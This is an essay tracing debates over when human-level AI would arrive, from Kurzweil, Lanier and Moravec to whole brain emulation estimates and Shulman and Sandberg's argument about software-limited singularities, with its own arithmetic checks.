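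Bostrom presented the 2008 postscript as a clarification, though it reads like a retreat. He wrote that he had outlined "the case for" early superintelligence without denying that somebody could also outline a case against it. Since the original paper gave no overall probability, readers cannot tell how much his confidence had changed.

Bostrom did change his view of how much computing a detailed simulation might take. In 2005 the Blue Brain project planned to simulate 10,000 cortical neurons in fine detail on a computer with 2.28×10¹³ FLOPS. Bostrom scaled this up to about 2×10¹⁹ FLOPS for a whole brain, two hundred times his old upper figure. With the 10¹¹ neurons he uses in his own paper, the total would be 2×10²⁰, so he either made a mistake or counted only part of the brain. He treated his emulation estimate as a possible upper limit on the computing that intelligence requires.

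### The Stanford debate of April 2000

On 1 April 2000 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter held a public debate at Stanford University on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. He was responding to two 1999 books, by Kurzweil and Moravec, that predicted computers would overtake human intelligence in the coming century. The Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* includes his announcement of the debate, which links both books to Moore's law. Most surviving accounts are notes by audience members, so the speakers' exact words are uncertain.

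John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms (programs that improve candidate solutions by imitating natural selection), distinguished most clearly between hardware and software. In *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, an audience member, csy, quotes him as saying that "progress in software has not followed Moore's law". Craig Kaplan, in his notes in the Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls ... more* (2000), also reports that Holland saw nothing close to software doubling in effectiveness every 18 months. Holland expected intelligent machines eventually, but not by 2100. He thought that forecasts thirty years ahead had always failed unless a strong theory supported them, and that AI had no such theory.

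Holland used the game of Go as an example. Each row and column added to the board multiplies the number of possible positions, so a computer that gets exponentially faster can handle only a slightly bigger board. This is a good argument against programs that try to examine every position, but it doesn't apply to a program that can identify which positions to ignore. A program of that kind beat one of the world's best players in 2016.

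John Koza, who developed genetic programming, a related method for evolving whole programs, put more weight on hardware. By Kaplan's account, Koza estimated that the brain has 10¹² connections, each able to process information in about a thousandth of a second, and called one second of this processing, or 10¹⁵ operations, a "brain-second". His experiments had begun to match human performance on some problems when each had one to three brain-seconds of computing. At a billion operations a second, one brain-second takes about twelve days. Koza concluded, according to csy, that evolving the equivalent of a human mind would take far more computing power than anyone had.

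Koza's number looks like the other brain estimates, but he used it to measure the computing needed to find a program, which is closer to training compute than to running compute. Somebody could accept Moravec's figure for running a mind and still agree with Koza that the hardware was far too weak to discover one. Koza's unit is also probably too small, since Minsky and Kurzweil both put the number of connections in the brain at about 10¹⁴.

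In organism.earth's transcript of *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, Moravec agreed with most of what Kurzweil had said, but he expected the software to come from the robot industry rather than from reverse-engineering the brain, the route Kurzweil preferred. In 1979 a robot at Stanford had needed five hours to cross thirty metres of cluttered room. By 2000 a 1,000-MIPS computer could map a robot's surroundings in three dimensions about once a second, which Moravec thought was enough for a robot vacuum cleaner that people would buy. He expected sales to pay for better robots, which would be able to reason after thirty or forty years of small improvements. On this view, faster hardware leads to better software because each new level of computing power makes another product worth developing.

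Nobody on the panel seemed to doubt that Moore's law would continue or that intelligent machines were possible. That is weak evidence of a consensus, because csy also reports that Hofstadter admitted he had deliberately invited no serious doubters.

### Lanier on why programs don't improve like chips

Seven months later the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, made Holland's complaint much more fully in *One Half a Manifesto* (Lanier, 2000). He accepted the hardware trend, expecting cheap computers a million times faster than his own within about thirty years, and thought it reasonable to wonder whether such a machine could do whatever a brain does. But he objected to the belief that Moore's law would improve the quality of programs as well as the speed of machines. The "Great Shame" of computer science, he wrote, was that people didn't seem able to write much better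 software as computers got much faster.

Lanier's main explanation was that software is brittle. It "breaks before it bends", meaning a small fault can stop a program completely where a living thing would cope. As programs grow, they fill up with old code, and programmers must handle many small incompatibilities between parts that other people wrote for other purposes. New chips also create pressure to release new versions quickly, which leaves little time to make the next programmer's job easier.

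Lanier also had a mathematical reason. For most important algorithms, doubling the size of the problem more than doubles the work. For example, if a program has to compare every item in a collection with every other, a computer a hundred times faster can handle only ten times as many items in the same time.

His example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop so that he could search them. Ten years earlier it had taken about an hour, but on a far faster laptop it had to run overnight. The example is weaker than it sounds, because part of the delay came from hardware. By his own account, disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections that read the disks. The new laptop was presumably also indexing many more files.

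Lanier objected to forecasts of machine intelligence on the grounds that somebody would have to write the first program able to improve itself, and people had shown no evidence that they could. He considered whether a neural network might simply grow until it could rewrite its own operating system, but his only argument against this was an analogy. In every system he knew of, the parts that can change fast can't change very much. Germs, for example, soon adapt to a new drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. He left open whether software is unwieldy by nature or because of human error, and offered only "metaphorical support" for the first view. His argument was persuasive about the programs of 2000, but much less so about what future programs would have to be like.

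### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, answered that software was also improving exponentially, but more slowly. He estimated that the productivity of software development doubled about every six years, while the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every year. His evidence came from his own companies, where teams of three or four people were doing in a few months what, 25 years earlier, had taken a dozen or more people a year or more. If "a few months" means three, the work had fallen from about 144 person-months to about 10, so productivity had doubled every six and a half years.

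If both rates had held from 2001 until 2020, when he expected the hardware to be ready, the gains would have been

hardware: 2¹⁹ ≈ 520,000 times,
programmers' productivity: 2^(19/6) ≈ 9 times.

The estimate largely supports Lanier's point about the gap. It also can't be used to predict when human-level AI will arrive, because a team that writes code nine times faster still has to work out what the code should do. A prediction would also require knowing how much programming human-level AI needs, which hardly anyone had claimed to know since Turing's guess in 1950.

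Kurzweil also compared speech recognition programs from 1985 and 2001. The 1985 program cost $5,000, recognized 1,000 words, needed three hours of training on the user's voice and couldn't process continuous speech. The 2001 program cost $50, recognized 100,000 words, needed five minutes of training and could process continuous speech. But the later program also ran on a much faster computer, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from better software. Moravec had used the progress of speech recognition as evidence for the importance of hardware.

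Kurzweil had a better answer on reliability. Complicated programs were already landing aircraft and monitoring patients with very few failures, so size alone doesn't make software collapse. He thought people put up with slow programs because they kept asking for new features, and he invited Lanier to try working on a fifteen-year-old computer.

In a follow-up, *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), Lanier asked whether Kurzweil was picking points that fit the curves he wanted. He wrote that a pessimist could do the same with space exploration by starting with Sputnik and the Apollo missions and ending with the then-recent failures on Mars. Kurzweil replied that the trends in computing became clearer as he added more machines to his graphs. This is a fair defence of the hardware trend, but he had no comparable data for software.

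Kurzweil's most important answer to Lanier concerned programs that learn. He agreed that nobody would write human intelligence link by link like a giant version of CYC. In his own field, pattern recognition, engineers set up a neural network or a similar system and let it organize itself, and it could then behave in complex ways they had not foreseen. The brittleness Lanier described comes mostly from instructions that people write and have to keep consistent with each other, and a learning system can become more complex without anyone writing more of them. This answers the claim that large programs must be brittle, but it doesn't show that anyone knew how to build a learning system with human abilities.

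### Kurzweil's plan for the software

In 2001, Kurzweil called hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level AI. He expected a computer with the brain's capacity to cost $1,000 by 2020, and the software to follow around 2030. He kept this ten-year lag in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which gives the calculations behind the hardware date.

Kurzweil estimated the computation needed to match the brain's abilities by scaling up from parts of it that researchers had already modelled. Moravec's estimate for the retina scales to 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the whole brain. The engineer Lloyd Watts, who had modelled how people locate sounds, estimated that matching human performance at this takes 10¹¹. The regions responsible contain at least a thousandth of the brain's neurons, which again suggests about 10¹⁴. A University of Texas simulation of 10⁴ neurons of the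 cerebellum took 10⁸, which scales to 10¹⁵. Kurzweil then chose 10¹⁶ to be conservative. The agreement between these figures is only partly reassuring, because researchers modelled those parts early on account of their being relatively easy to understand. The parts that do abstract reasoning might need more computation.

Copying a particular person's mind would take a closer simulation. For that he calculated

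10¹⁴ connections × 200 signals per second × 1,000 calculations per signal ≈ 10¹⁹ calculations per second.

So 10¹⁶ is a functional estimate and 10¹⁹ an emulation estimate, and his dates for human-level AI depend on the lower one.

Kurzweil expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second early in the 2010s. By extending the price trend, he predicted that a $1,000 computer would match that speed by 2025, then moved the date up to about 2020 by assuming specialized chips and the use of idle computers on the internet. Rathi counts the 2020 forecast as a success because the supercomputer Fugaku was fast enough, but Fugaku cost about a billion dollars. An H100 chip has a tenth of the required speed, if one FLOP counts as one calculation. At the March 2026 price of $2.35 an hour per chip, renting ten for three years would cost about $620,000. Rent also covers electricity and the owner's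 profit, but these can't explain why the total is several hundred times Kurzweil's $1,000. With Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ for the brain, the same calculation gives about $6,200, so much of the error comes from Kurzweil's decision to be conservative and use a higher estimate.

Kurzweil proposed to develop the software by finding out how each region of the brain works, writing a program that does the same thing, and combining the results with existing AI methods. His main example was again Watts, who had modelled more than a dozen regions involved in hearing. A speech recognition system that used this model as its first stage could pick out one speaker against background noise. In 2001 Kurzweil expected detailed models of all the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years.

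Kurzweil supported the plan by arguing that the brain's initial design must be fairly simple. After compression, the human genome holds only 30 to 100 million bytes of information, less than the program Microsoft Word, and only about half of that describes the brain. The rest of the brain's complexity, he argued, comes from growth and experience. This suggests that the software need not be a vast hand-written program, but a short program can still be very hard to find. And if most of the brain's complexity comes from experience, a machine has to get it from experience too, which takes training compute. His hardware figures cover only running the finished system.

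The plan's timing depended on trends in neuroscience. Kurzweil reported that the resolution of brain scanning and the size of brain databases were both doubling about every year, and he expected understanding to follow soon after. But a database can double in size without anybody understanding the brain twice as well. AI Impacts objects in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* that he never measured the growth of understanding in years or compared it with the growth of hardware, so his argument doesn't show that the software would be ready in time. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen criticized the same step in 2011.

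Progress since then has been slow by Kurzweil's standard. Rathi's examples from 2021 include a model of the cerebellum that reproduced a single eye reflex, and he thought the necessary scanning technology would probably not exist before the 2030s. Kurzweil had said, however, that reverse-engineering the brain was not the only route to human-level AI. Developers of language models in the 2020s took a different route, which did not require a working model of every region of the brain.

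## Simulating whole brains: hardware requirements and missing knowledge

Kurzweil's plan for the software required working out what each region of the brain does. Whole brain emulation would skip most of that work by scanning one brain in fine detail and building a computer model of its parts, accurate enough to behave as the original did. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set out the steps and estimated how much computing they would take, drawing on a May 2007 workshop in Oxford of specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing.

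They thought simulating a brain would require a database of its components and the rules by which each component changes from moment to moment. Nobody would have to know why a piece of cortex has the structure it has. Similarly, an emulator that reproduces an old computer's processor and memory can run the old programs even if the emulator's programmer has never read their code.

A brain emulation has to produce behavior through the same internal processes as the original brain. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a language model trained on somebody's diary would not count, because it would probably make up any childhood memory that the diary leaves out.

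An accurate copy of a person's brain should do the cognitive work that the person could do, so it would count as human-level AI even if nobody had a theory of intelligence. Emulation also seemed easier to forecast. Sandberg and Bostrom complained that AI had no clear measure of how far away success was, whereas emulation had a well-defined goal that people might reach by extending existing technology. If scanning and brain modelling kept up, the date of the first emulation would depend on the price of computing. The hardware claim here concerns the computing power needed to run an emulation, which is a much more demanding standard than Moravec's functional estimate.

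The plan works only if a model can leave out the brain's finest details and still behave correctly. Computers can be modeled this way, since you can predict what a program will do from its bits without tracking the electric currents underneath. Turbulent fluids can't, because small disturbances keep affecting the large flow. Sandberg and Bostrom admitted that nobody knew at what scale the brain's details stop mattering, or whether there is such a scale. They also acknowledged that researchers would need some understanding of brain function, at least to recognize which data are relevant and to test the result.

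### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules down to quantum interactions between molecules. Simulating a brain at a finer level takes more computing but less understanding, because scientists know basic mechanics far better than they know what a brain region computes. Hardware can therefore substitute for understanding, but the amount needed rises very quickly. In an informal poll, most workshop participants expected emulation to need a level of detail between 4 and 6. Two hoped that a coarser model would do, and two thought the first emulations might have to go down to level 8 or 9.

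The table gives the figures for some of the levels. The dates are the earliest years in which $1 million would buy enough processing power to run a human brain in real time.

| Level | What the model tracks | FLOPS | Memory (terabytes) | Date, ordinary computer trend | Date, supercomputer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Population model | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 | 2023 | 2008 |
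| 4. Spiking network | Each neuron's pulses and each synapse's state | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels in each section of a neuron | 10²² | 10,000 | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6. Metabolome | Also the concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ | 2087 | 2044 |
| 7. Proteome | Also proteins and gene expression | 10²⁶ | 10⁷ | 2093 | 2048 |
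| 10. Single molecules | The position of every molecule | 10⁴³ | 3×10¹⁴ | 2201 | 2111 |

The FLOPS figures are simple products. For electrophysiology, Sandberg and Bostrom divided the brain's neurons into 10¹⁵ small compartments and calculated

10¹⁵ compartments × 10³ operations × 10⁴ time steps per second = 10²² FLOPS.

For the metabolome, they assumed ten times as many compartments and a hundred chemicals in each, and got 10²⁵. At the spiking level, they assumed 10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations and 10³ steps, which multiply to 10¹⁹, but they printed 10¹⁸. They called the inputs order-of-magnitude guesses and "quite debatable", and argued that precision hardly mattered because a tenfold error would shift a predicted date by only about five years.

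The choice of price trend matters much more. Computing per dollar had been growing tenfold every 6.4 years for ordinary computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers, and this difference shifts the projected date for the spiking network by 23 years and for the metabolome by 43. A project with $1 billion to spend could afford each level 11 to 19 years sooner. Sandberg and Bostrom roughly concluded that emulating a human brain should be possible before 2050 if level 5 is detailed enough.

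Judging by rental prices, the supercomputer forecast of $1 million by 2019 was much too optimistic. A thousand H100 chips, with a combined peak speed of about 10¹⁸ FLOPS, would cost about $62 million to rent for three years at the March 2026 price of $2.35 an hour each. At the slower rate of price decline, that cost would take about eleven years to fall sixtyfold to $1 million. It would reach that level in the late 2030s, slightly earlier than forecast for ordinary computers.

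Sandberg and Bostrom expected computing power and funding for big automated scanning facilities to limit large simulations. Some readers remembered mainly the computing power. For example, *From Mostly Harmless to Civilization-Threatening* (Sotala, 2010) cited their roadmap for the view that emulation was achievable in the near future "with computing power as the main constraint".

### Cat-scale and one percent of a human

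In 2005 Izhikevich simulated 10¹¹ neurons, as many as a human brain contains, and 10¹⁵ synapses on 27 processors. One second of activity took 50 days to simulate. Sandberg and Bostrom thought his method was poorly suited to emulation because a program that keeps regenerating its connections cannot store the wiring of a real brain.

A much more famous simulation followed in November 2009. In *Archives for 2009*, Modha (2009) describes how his IBM team simulated about a billion neurons and ten trillion synapses, more than a cat's cerebral cortex has, on a supercomputer with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory. The model ran roughly 100 to 1,000 times slower than a brain. Its largest version had 1.62 billion neurons, which the team estimated to be about 4.5 percent of the human cortex.

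The team based the connections on statistics about mammalian cortex, including some from a detailed study of cats, and let the synapses change strength. When they stimulated the model, activity spread between groups of neurons much as it does in experiments on real brains. The network also alternated between active and quiet periods, as brains do in sleep. But it did not behave like a cat. Modha wrote that the cat-scale simulation "does not chase the rat", and that neuroscientists could not yet say how to wire up a cognitive system.

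His forecast for a human-scale version, however, depended only on the computer. The machine had a speed of 0.5×10¹⁵ FLOPS and simulated 4.5 percent of a human cortex at one eighty-third of real time, so a whole cortex in real time would need

0.5×10¹⁵ × 83 ÷ 0.045 ≈ 9×10¹⁷ FLOPS,

close to the roadmap's figure for a spiking network. By extending the supercomputer trend, Modha expected such a machine in 2019. The fastest supercomputer in the world at the end of 2021 still had only about half that speed.

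Within a week Henry Markram, who led the rival Blue Brain project in Lausanne, wrote to IBM's chief technology officer to protest. *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam* (Burt, 2009) reported that Markram called the work a hoax and a "PR stunt". On technical grounds, he objected that IBM had reduced each neuron to a point, without branches or detailed ion channels. He argued that anyone with a big enough computer could make a billion points interact, and that the result was nowhere near a cat's brain.

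He was right about the cat claim, but his attack was partly unfair to Modha. IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) reports that Modha kept correcting journalists who left out the word "scale". It also reports that other specialists admired the programming, which spread the work across the processors with a deviation of only 0.3 percent. The paper won its prize for high-performance computing.

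In a book excerpt, Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung points out that Markram's objection also applied to Markram's own project. Its simulated neurons were far more realistic, with hundreds of electrical compartments each, but his team did not know how real cortical neurons connect to one another and assumed that synapses form at random wherever branches touch. Seung also thought that neither project had a good way to tell whether it was making progress, because comparing a simulation with the real animal is useful only once the two are fairly similar. In Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*, the computational neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski judged that the activity in both models resembled sleep rhythms or epilepsy far more than the behaviour of a cat. Neither model had senses,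 muscles or a cerebellum, the brain region that organizes movement.

In 2009 Markram nevertheless said it was possible to build a human brain within ten years. The two rivals disagreed bitterly about what a neuron model should contain, but both expected something like a human brain by 2019.

The next record came from Japan. RIKEN's *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013) describes a network of 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses, about 1 percent of the human brain. The simulation used all 82,944 processors of the K computer and took 40 minutes to reproduce one second of activity, so it ran 2,400 times slower than a brain. According to OIST, the Okinawa institute that took part, it had only 6 percent more neurons and 16 percent more synapses than the previous record.

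This simulation was biologically simpler than IBM's. Four fifths of the neurons excited their targets and the rest inhibited them, all followed the same equation with the same settings, and the program connected them at random (Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues, 2014, *Spiking network simulation code for petascale computers*). RIKEN said the team was testing the software and the machine, and did not expect to learn anything new about the brain.

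The team did learn a good deal about hardware. The network used about a petabyte (1,000 terabytes) of memory. When a neuron's thousands of targets are scattered over a huge machine, most processors that hold any of them hold only one, and the records for tracking that one connection can take more memory than the connection itself. Kunkel and colleagues put much of their work into shrinking these records. One change saved 8 bytes per synapse, or 83 terabytes across 10.4 trillion synapses.

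Arithmetic speed is a poor guide to the cost of such a program. The K computer had a peak speed of 11.3×10¹⁵ FLOPS, according to *Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer*. A machine that used its processors in the same way would need 2,400 times that speed to run 1 percent of a brain in real time, and

11.3×10¹⁵ × 2,400 × 100 ≈ 3×10²¹ FLOPS

for all of it. This is about 3,000 times what the IBM figures imply, although both teams used simple spiking neurons. Most of the difference probably reflects time that K's processors spent waiting for data, as well as differences between the programs.

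Markus Diesmann, who led the K computer project, concluded that computers about a hundred times larger could simulate the whole brain at the level of individual neurons and synapses. By 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues report, research groups had run simplified simulations approaching human scale on large clusters of graphics chips, again as feasibility tests. Diesmann was roughly right about the computers, but a network of that size with invented wiring cannot reproduce any particular person's memories or skills.

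### The worm with 302 neurons

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and John White and colleagues published a map of the connections between them in 1986. Nobody has yet emulated the worm, which suggests that emulation takes more than a wiring diagram and a fast enough computer.

The computing is certainly available. Dividing the roadmap's totals by 10¹¹ neurons gives 10⁷ FLOPS per neuron for a spiking network and 10¹¹ for electrophysiology, so the worm would need

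302 × 10⁷ ≈ 3×10⁹ FLOPS, or 302 × 10¹¹ ≈ 3×10¹³ FLOPS.

One H100 has about thirty times the larger figure, as did the fastest supercomputer of 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that modest clusters could already handle detailed models of snail, ant and fruit fly brains, and saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate. They also noted that detailed measurements of how the worm's neurons behave electrically were missing.

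Seung explains why this gap is so serious. Most of the worm's neurons don't fire pulses, so the standard simple models don't apply to them. Their small size also makes them harder to measure than the neurons of mice or people. The 1986 map showed where the synapses were but not whether each one excites or inhibits its target, and a program with those effects wrong would behave nothing like a worm, even if its connections were right.

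IEEE Spectrum reported the same lack of knowledge across the field in 2009. No one had simulated even a fruit fly reacting to sugar water. The neuroscientist Jim Olds said that his field needed "an Einstein of neuroscience", because nobody knew which component of the brain a model must reproduce to think. McCarthy had joked that AI needed several Einsteins, and emulation was supposed to make them unnecessary.

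One reason to be cautious about generalizing from the worm to larger brains is biological. Its 302 neurons fall into about a hundred types, so researchers may need a separate model for nearly every neuron. Human neurons are far more repetitive, and a model of one type might serve for millions of cells. Seung therefore thinks that most of the information in a human brain is in the wiring, while in the worm the cell models might hold more. An accurate simulation of the worm could be harder to build, per neuron, than one of a mouse.

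The other reason there is still no digital worm after forty years is that few people have tried to build one. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. But the lack of interest can't have been due to a lack of processors, so the worm is still good evidence that affordable computing would not by itself bring emulation soon afterwards.

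### Brain maps and models by 2025

Researchers have since gained some of the missing knowledge. Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten complete wiring maps of the worm, but even the best recordings capture only about half of its neurons at once. Models that connect a simulated nervous system to a simulated body now reproduce some basic worm behaviours. The team also rated brain models of several species on ten kinds of realism, and none scored highly on all ten.

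Researchers have made more impressive progress on the fruit fly. An adult fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, and scientists have completely mapped a female's brain and a male's entire central nervous system. Whole-brain models built on these maps have correctly predicted how neurons respond in circuits for feeding and grooming. That comes close to passing the sugar-water test, which nobody could pass in 2009, and the advance came from having the map. A single graphics chip can now run an insect-sized network.

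Maps of mammalian brains are much less complete. The largest dense map of a mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre, or about 0.2 percent of the brain, and contains roughly 120,000 neurons. A mapped human sample of the same size makes up 0.00007 percent of the brain, and people had fully checked only 104 of its approximately 16,000 neurons.

Mapping is also expensive, although the price has fallen. The original worm map cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent work on zebrafish larvae cost about $100. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and mapping a human brain's 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for the mouse of $200 to $300 million for imaging and $7 to $21 billion for people to correct the automatic tracing of neurons. Newer AI tracing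 programs have begun to reduce this labour. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that the price will fall to about $1 per neuron by 2030.

Recording activity may be harder to scale than mapping. Researchers can spend years mapping preserved tissue, but they have to record activity from a living animal, and the best methods reach about a million neurons in a mouse, around 1 percent of its brain. Physical limits may prevent anyone from recording a whole mammalian brain cell by cell. If so, researchers will have to infer how each neuron behaves from its shape, connections and molecules, which they don't yet know how to do. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning the rules for this inference from worms, fish and flies, where researchers can measure both structure and activity, and then applying them to larger brains.

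Computing hardware still matters for simulating mammal brains, mostly because of memory and the speed of communication between chips. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple mouse model needs about 10¹⁴ FLOPS and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. One Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chip is fast enough but has only 0.288 terabytes. In the web version of their report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, they estimate 5×10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOPS for a mouse, at least fifty times more. That is five to ten H100s at peak speed, a trivial expense compared with a brain map costing billions. For a human brain, they estimate 10¹⁹ FLOPS and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory, or about ten thousand H100s counting speed alone.

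Unlike the roadmap, the summary describes the main barrier as a shortage of good experimental data, "not hardware or algorithms". According to the summary, a project costing a few hundred million dollars could emulate an animal with fewer than a million neurons within the decade. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation?* suggests that simulating a human brain is probably a few decades away.

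The missing knowledge also makes the hardware requirements uncertain. Zanichelli and colleagues still list it as an open question which details an emulation needs, including whether it must model the chemicals that adjust neurons' activity and the brain cells that aren't neurons. Grace calculated in 2015 that running the roadmap's three main levels would cost about $100,000, $1 billion and $1 trillion an hour. At the March 2026 price of an H100, the cheapest would cost about $2,350 an hour and the most expensive $23.5 billion. Cheaper chips have lowered both ends of the range, but narrowing it requires progress in neuroscience. If that takes decades, computers will presumably keep improving, and there could be a hardware overhang, with far more computing power available than the first emulation needs.

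## Shulman and Sandberg's 2010 argument that software sets the date

A hardware overhang could arise with any kind of AI, not just brain emulation, if the software takes longer to discover than the hardware takes to get cheap. Carl Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Anders Sandberg, co-author of the emulation roadmap, worked out the consequences in a talk at a philosophy conference in Munich in October 2010. The "singularity" in their title is an intelligence explosion, in which each AI designs a better one until machines far surpass people. The hardware claim here is about the computing power to run an AI being available at a low price. They asked how many human-level programs the available computers could run when somebody finished the first one.

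### The hardware argument

The talk began with an argument for expecting all this fairly soon. Sandberg set it out the next day in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010):

1. Moore's law will make processors with human-level power cheap by, for example, 2040.
2. Within 30 years of that, cheap processors will lead to human-level AI.
3. Human-level AI will lead to an intelligence explosion.
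4. So there will be an intelligence explosion by 2070.

The dates leave no time for the third step, so the explosion would have to follow almost immediately. Shulman and Sandberg (2010) make a more modest argument in their conference paper, *Implications of a software-limited singularity*. They allow two decades for the software instead of three, say only that it would "probably" arrive in that time, and go no further than predicting human-level AI before 2060.

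Shulman and Sandberg attribute the argument to Moravec, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge. Moravec fits well, because he supported the second premise in 1998 by saying that AI programs tend to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster machines. Vinge fits less well. In his 1993 essay, which circulates as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, he forecast from hardware trends, but he expected the software to be "a tricky process" and thought self-aware machines would probably arrive only after hardware had substantially overtaken the brain. Shulman and Sandberg went on to analyse a situation close to this one.

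Sandberg thought the first premise was "pretty plausible" and the third moderately plausible, since people could copy a skilled AI and run it fast, and evolution had not optimized humans for AI research. He wrote that critics usually attacked the second premise, and named Lanier, Hofstadter and the philosopher David Chalmers. Lanier had accepted the hardware trend but denied that software would keep up. Hofstadter doubted that extending hardware trends could give a date for AI, and was sceptical of any estimate measured in decades.

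Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, put the objection most directly. He thought the history of AI showed that the biggest bottleneck was "software, not hardware", because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He concluded that hardware trends were a poor guide to when human-level AI would arrive. He said he would be surprised to see it within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100. His standard was a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, which is easier to meet than doing virtually all the cognitive work that people can do. Chalmers did not dispute the third premise, and the first part of his paper defends a version of it.

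### Had a billion times more hardware made AI smarter?

Much of the talk covered evidence on whether better hardware makes AI perform better. Sandberg reported that in many fields the link existed but was "pretty weak". Faster machines had brought some striking improvements in chess, text processing and computer vision, and had let researchers evolve new algorithms and use larger datasets. The growing computer industry had also helped indirectly by drawing more clever people into the subject. But software improvements often seemed to produce bigger jumps in performance.

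His broadest evidence was that since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science about twentyfold, but AI had not become more intelligent on anything like that scale.

This comparison is weaker than it looks. By Moravec's account, a typical AI program had only about 1 MIPS until 1990, and 500 MIPS in 1998. If that went on doubling every year until 2010, it reached

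500 MIPS × 2¹² ≈ 2 million MIPS,

which is a gain of two millionfold, and researchers had had most of it for only a few years. Nobody can say what a billionfold gain in intelligence would look like either. If each doubling of hardware adds a fixed amount of ability, a billionfold increase is only thirty such steps, and thirty modest steps might be about what happened.

The evidence from individual fields is better because progress can be measured, for example by a chess program's rating or a vision program's error rate. It supports the view that hardware was not enough by itself, but it doesn't show that software could have advanced as far without faster machines, since researchers can only test a new algorithm on a machine fast enough to run it.

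### Discoveries that have to wait for each other

Sandberg argued that AI research has serial bottlenecks, meaning steps that have to happen one after another. New algorithms depend on rare insights, and researchers have to design an experiment, build it and wait for the result before they know what to try next. He thought 10,000 people working for one year probably couldn't beat 1,000 people working for ten, although both teams would put in 10,000 years of labour.

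Suppose human-level AI depends on ten discoveries, each of which builds on the one before and takes at least three years of experiments. The work then takes at least thirty years, however many people the field hires, and might take longer if it has too few. If AI is like this, progress will be slow and intermittent, and twenty times as many computer scientists will not make it twenty times faster.

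A little outside evidence supports this. The notes for an online reading group, *Superintelligence 6*, compare government funding for renewable energy with measures of how good the technology was. Funding rose steeply around 1980, but the measures of progress responded surprisingly little, and some followed almost straight lines. The compiler picked the example before knowing the result, but it is only one example, and funding may not affect energy technology the way adding researchers affects algorithms.

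Economic models of AI research now include the same idea. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* includes it as a "stepping on toes" effect, meaning that each extra researcher adds less when many work in parallel. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that standard models still understate the problem.

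But serial bottlenecks depend partly on hardware. If an experiment takes three years because the computer is slow, a faster computer speeds up the chain of discoveries. Moravec had said much the same about his robot vision programs. Shulman and Sandberg's claim that software sets the date applies better to the time researchers spend thinking at each step than to the time they spend waiting for a machine.

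### Early and gradual, or late and sudden

Shulman and Sandberg asked what each side of the dispute should expect after the first human-level AI is built, so their conclusion does not depend on software being the bottleneck.

Shulman and Sandberg assumed that an AI's effective intelligence grows in proportion to its hardware, because more hardware lets it run faster, think better or work as more copies. If the software is easy to write, the first human-level AI will appear as soon as some project can barely afford a machine to run it. Sandberg imagined this machine as a future equivalent of IBM's Sequoia supercomputer or Google's servers. Little computing power would be left for more copies, so any intelligence explosion could at first grow only as fast as the supply of hardware. If the software is hard to write, hardware will keep improving for years after it is powerful enough for human-level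 AI. Whoever writes the program can immediately run many copies, or very fast ones.

Suppose that one copy needs 10¹⁶ FLOPS to think at human speed. In year 0 that much hardware costs $100 million, and developers can get hold of 10¹⁷ FLOPS in total. Both the hardware that a dollar buys and the total available double every two years. The number of copies on the first day is

hardware available ÷ hardware per copy.

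| Year in which somebody finds the software | Cost of hardware for one copy | Hardware available (FLOPS) | Copies on the first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 10¹⁷ | 10 |
| 20 | About $100,000 | 10²⁰ | 10,000 |
| 40 | About $100 | 10²³ | 10 million |

If the software arrives in year 0, there are ten copies at first, twenty in year 2, and 10,000 in year 20. If it arrives in year 20, there are 10,000 at once. Sandberg thought late singularities were more dangerous because people would not have those two decades to watch the number grow and prepare for it. Most societies would be unprepared, there would be little time to make the AIs safe, and whoever developed them first would have a big advantage and a reason to cut corners.

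So optimists about software should expect an early and fairly smooth transition, while pessimists should expect a late and sharp one. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for a late and smooth transition.

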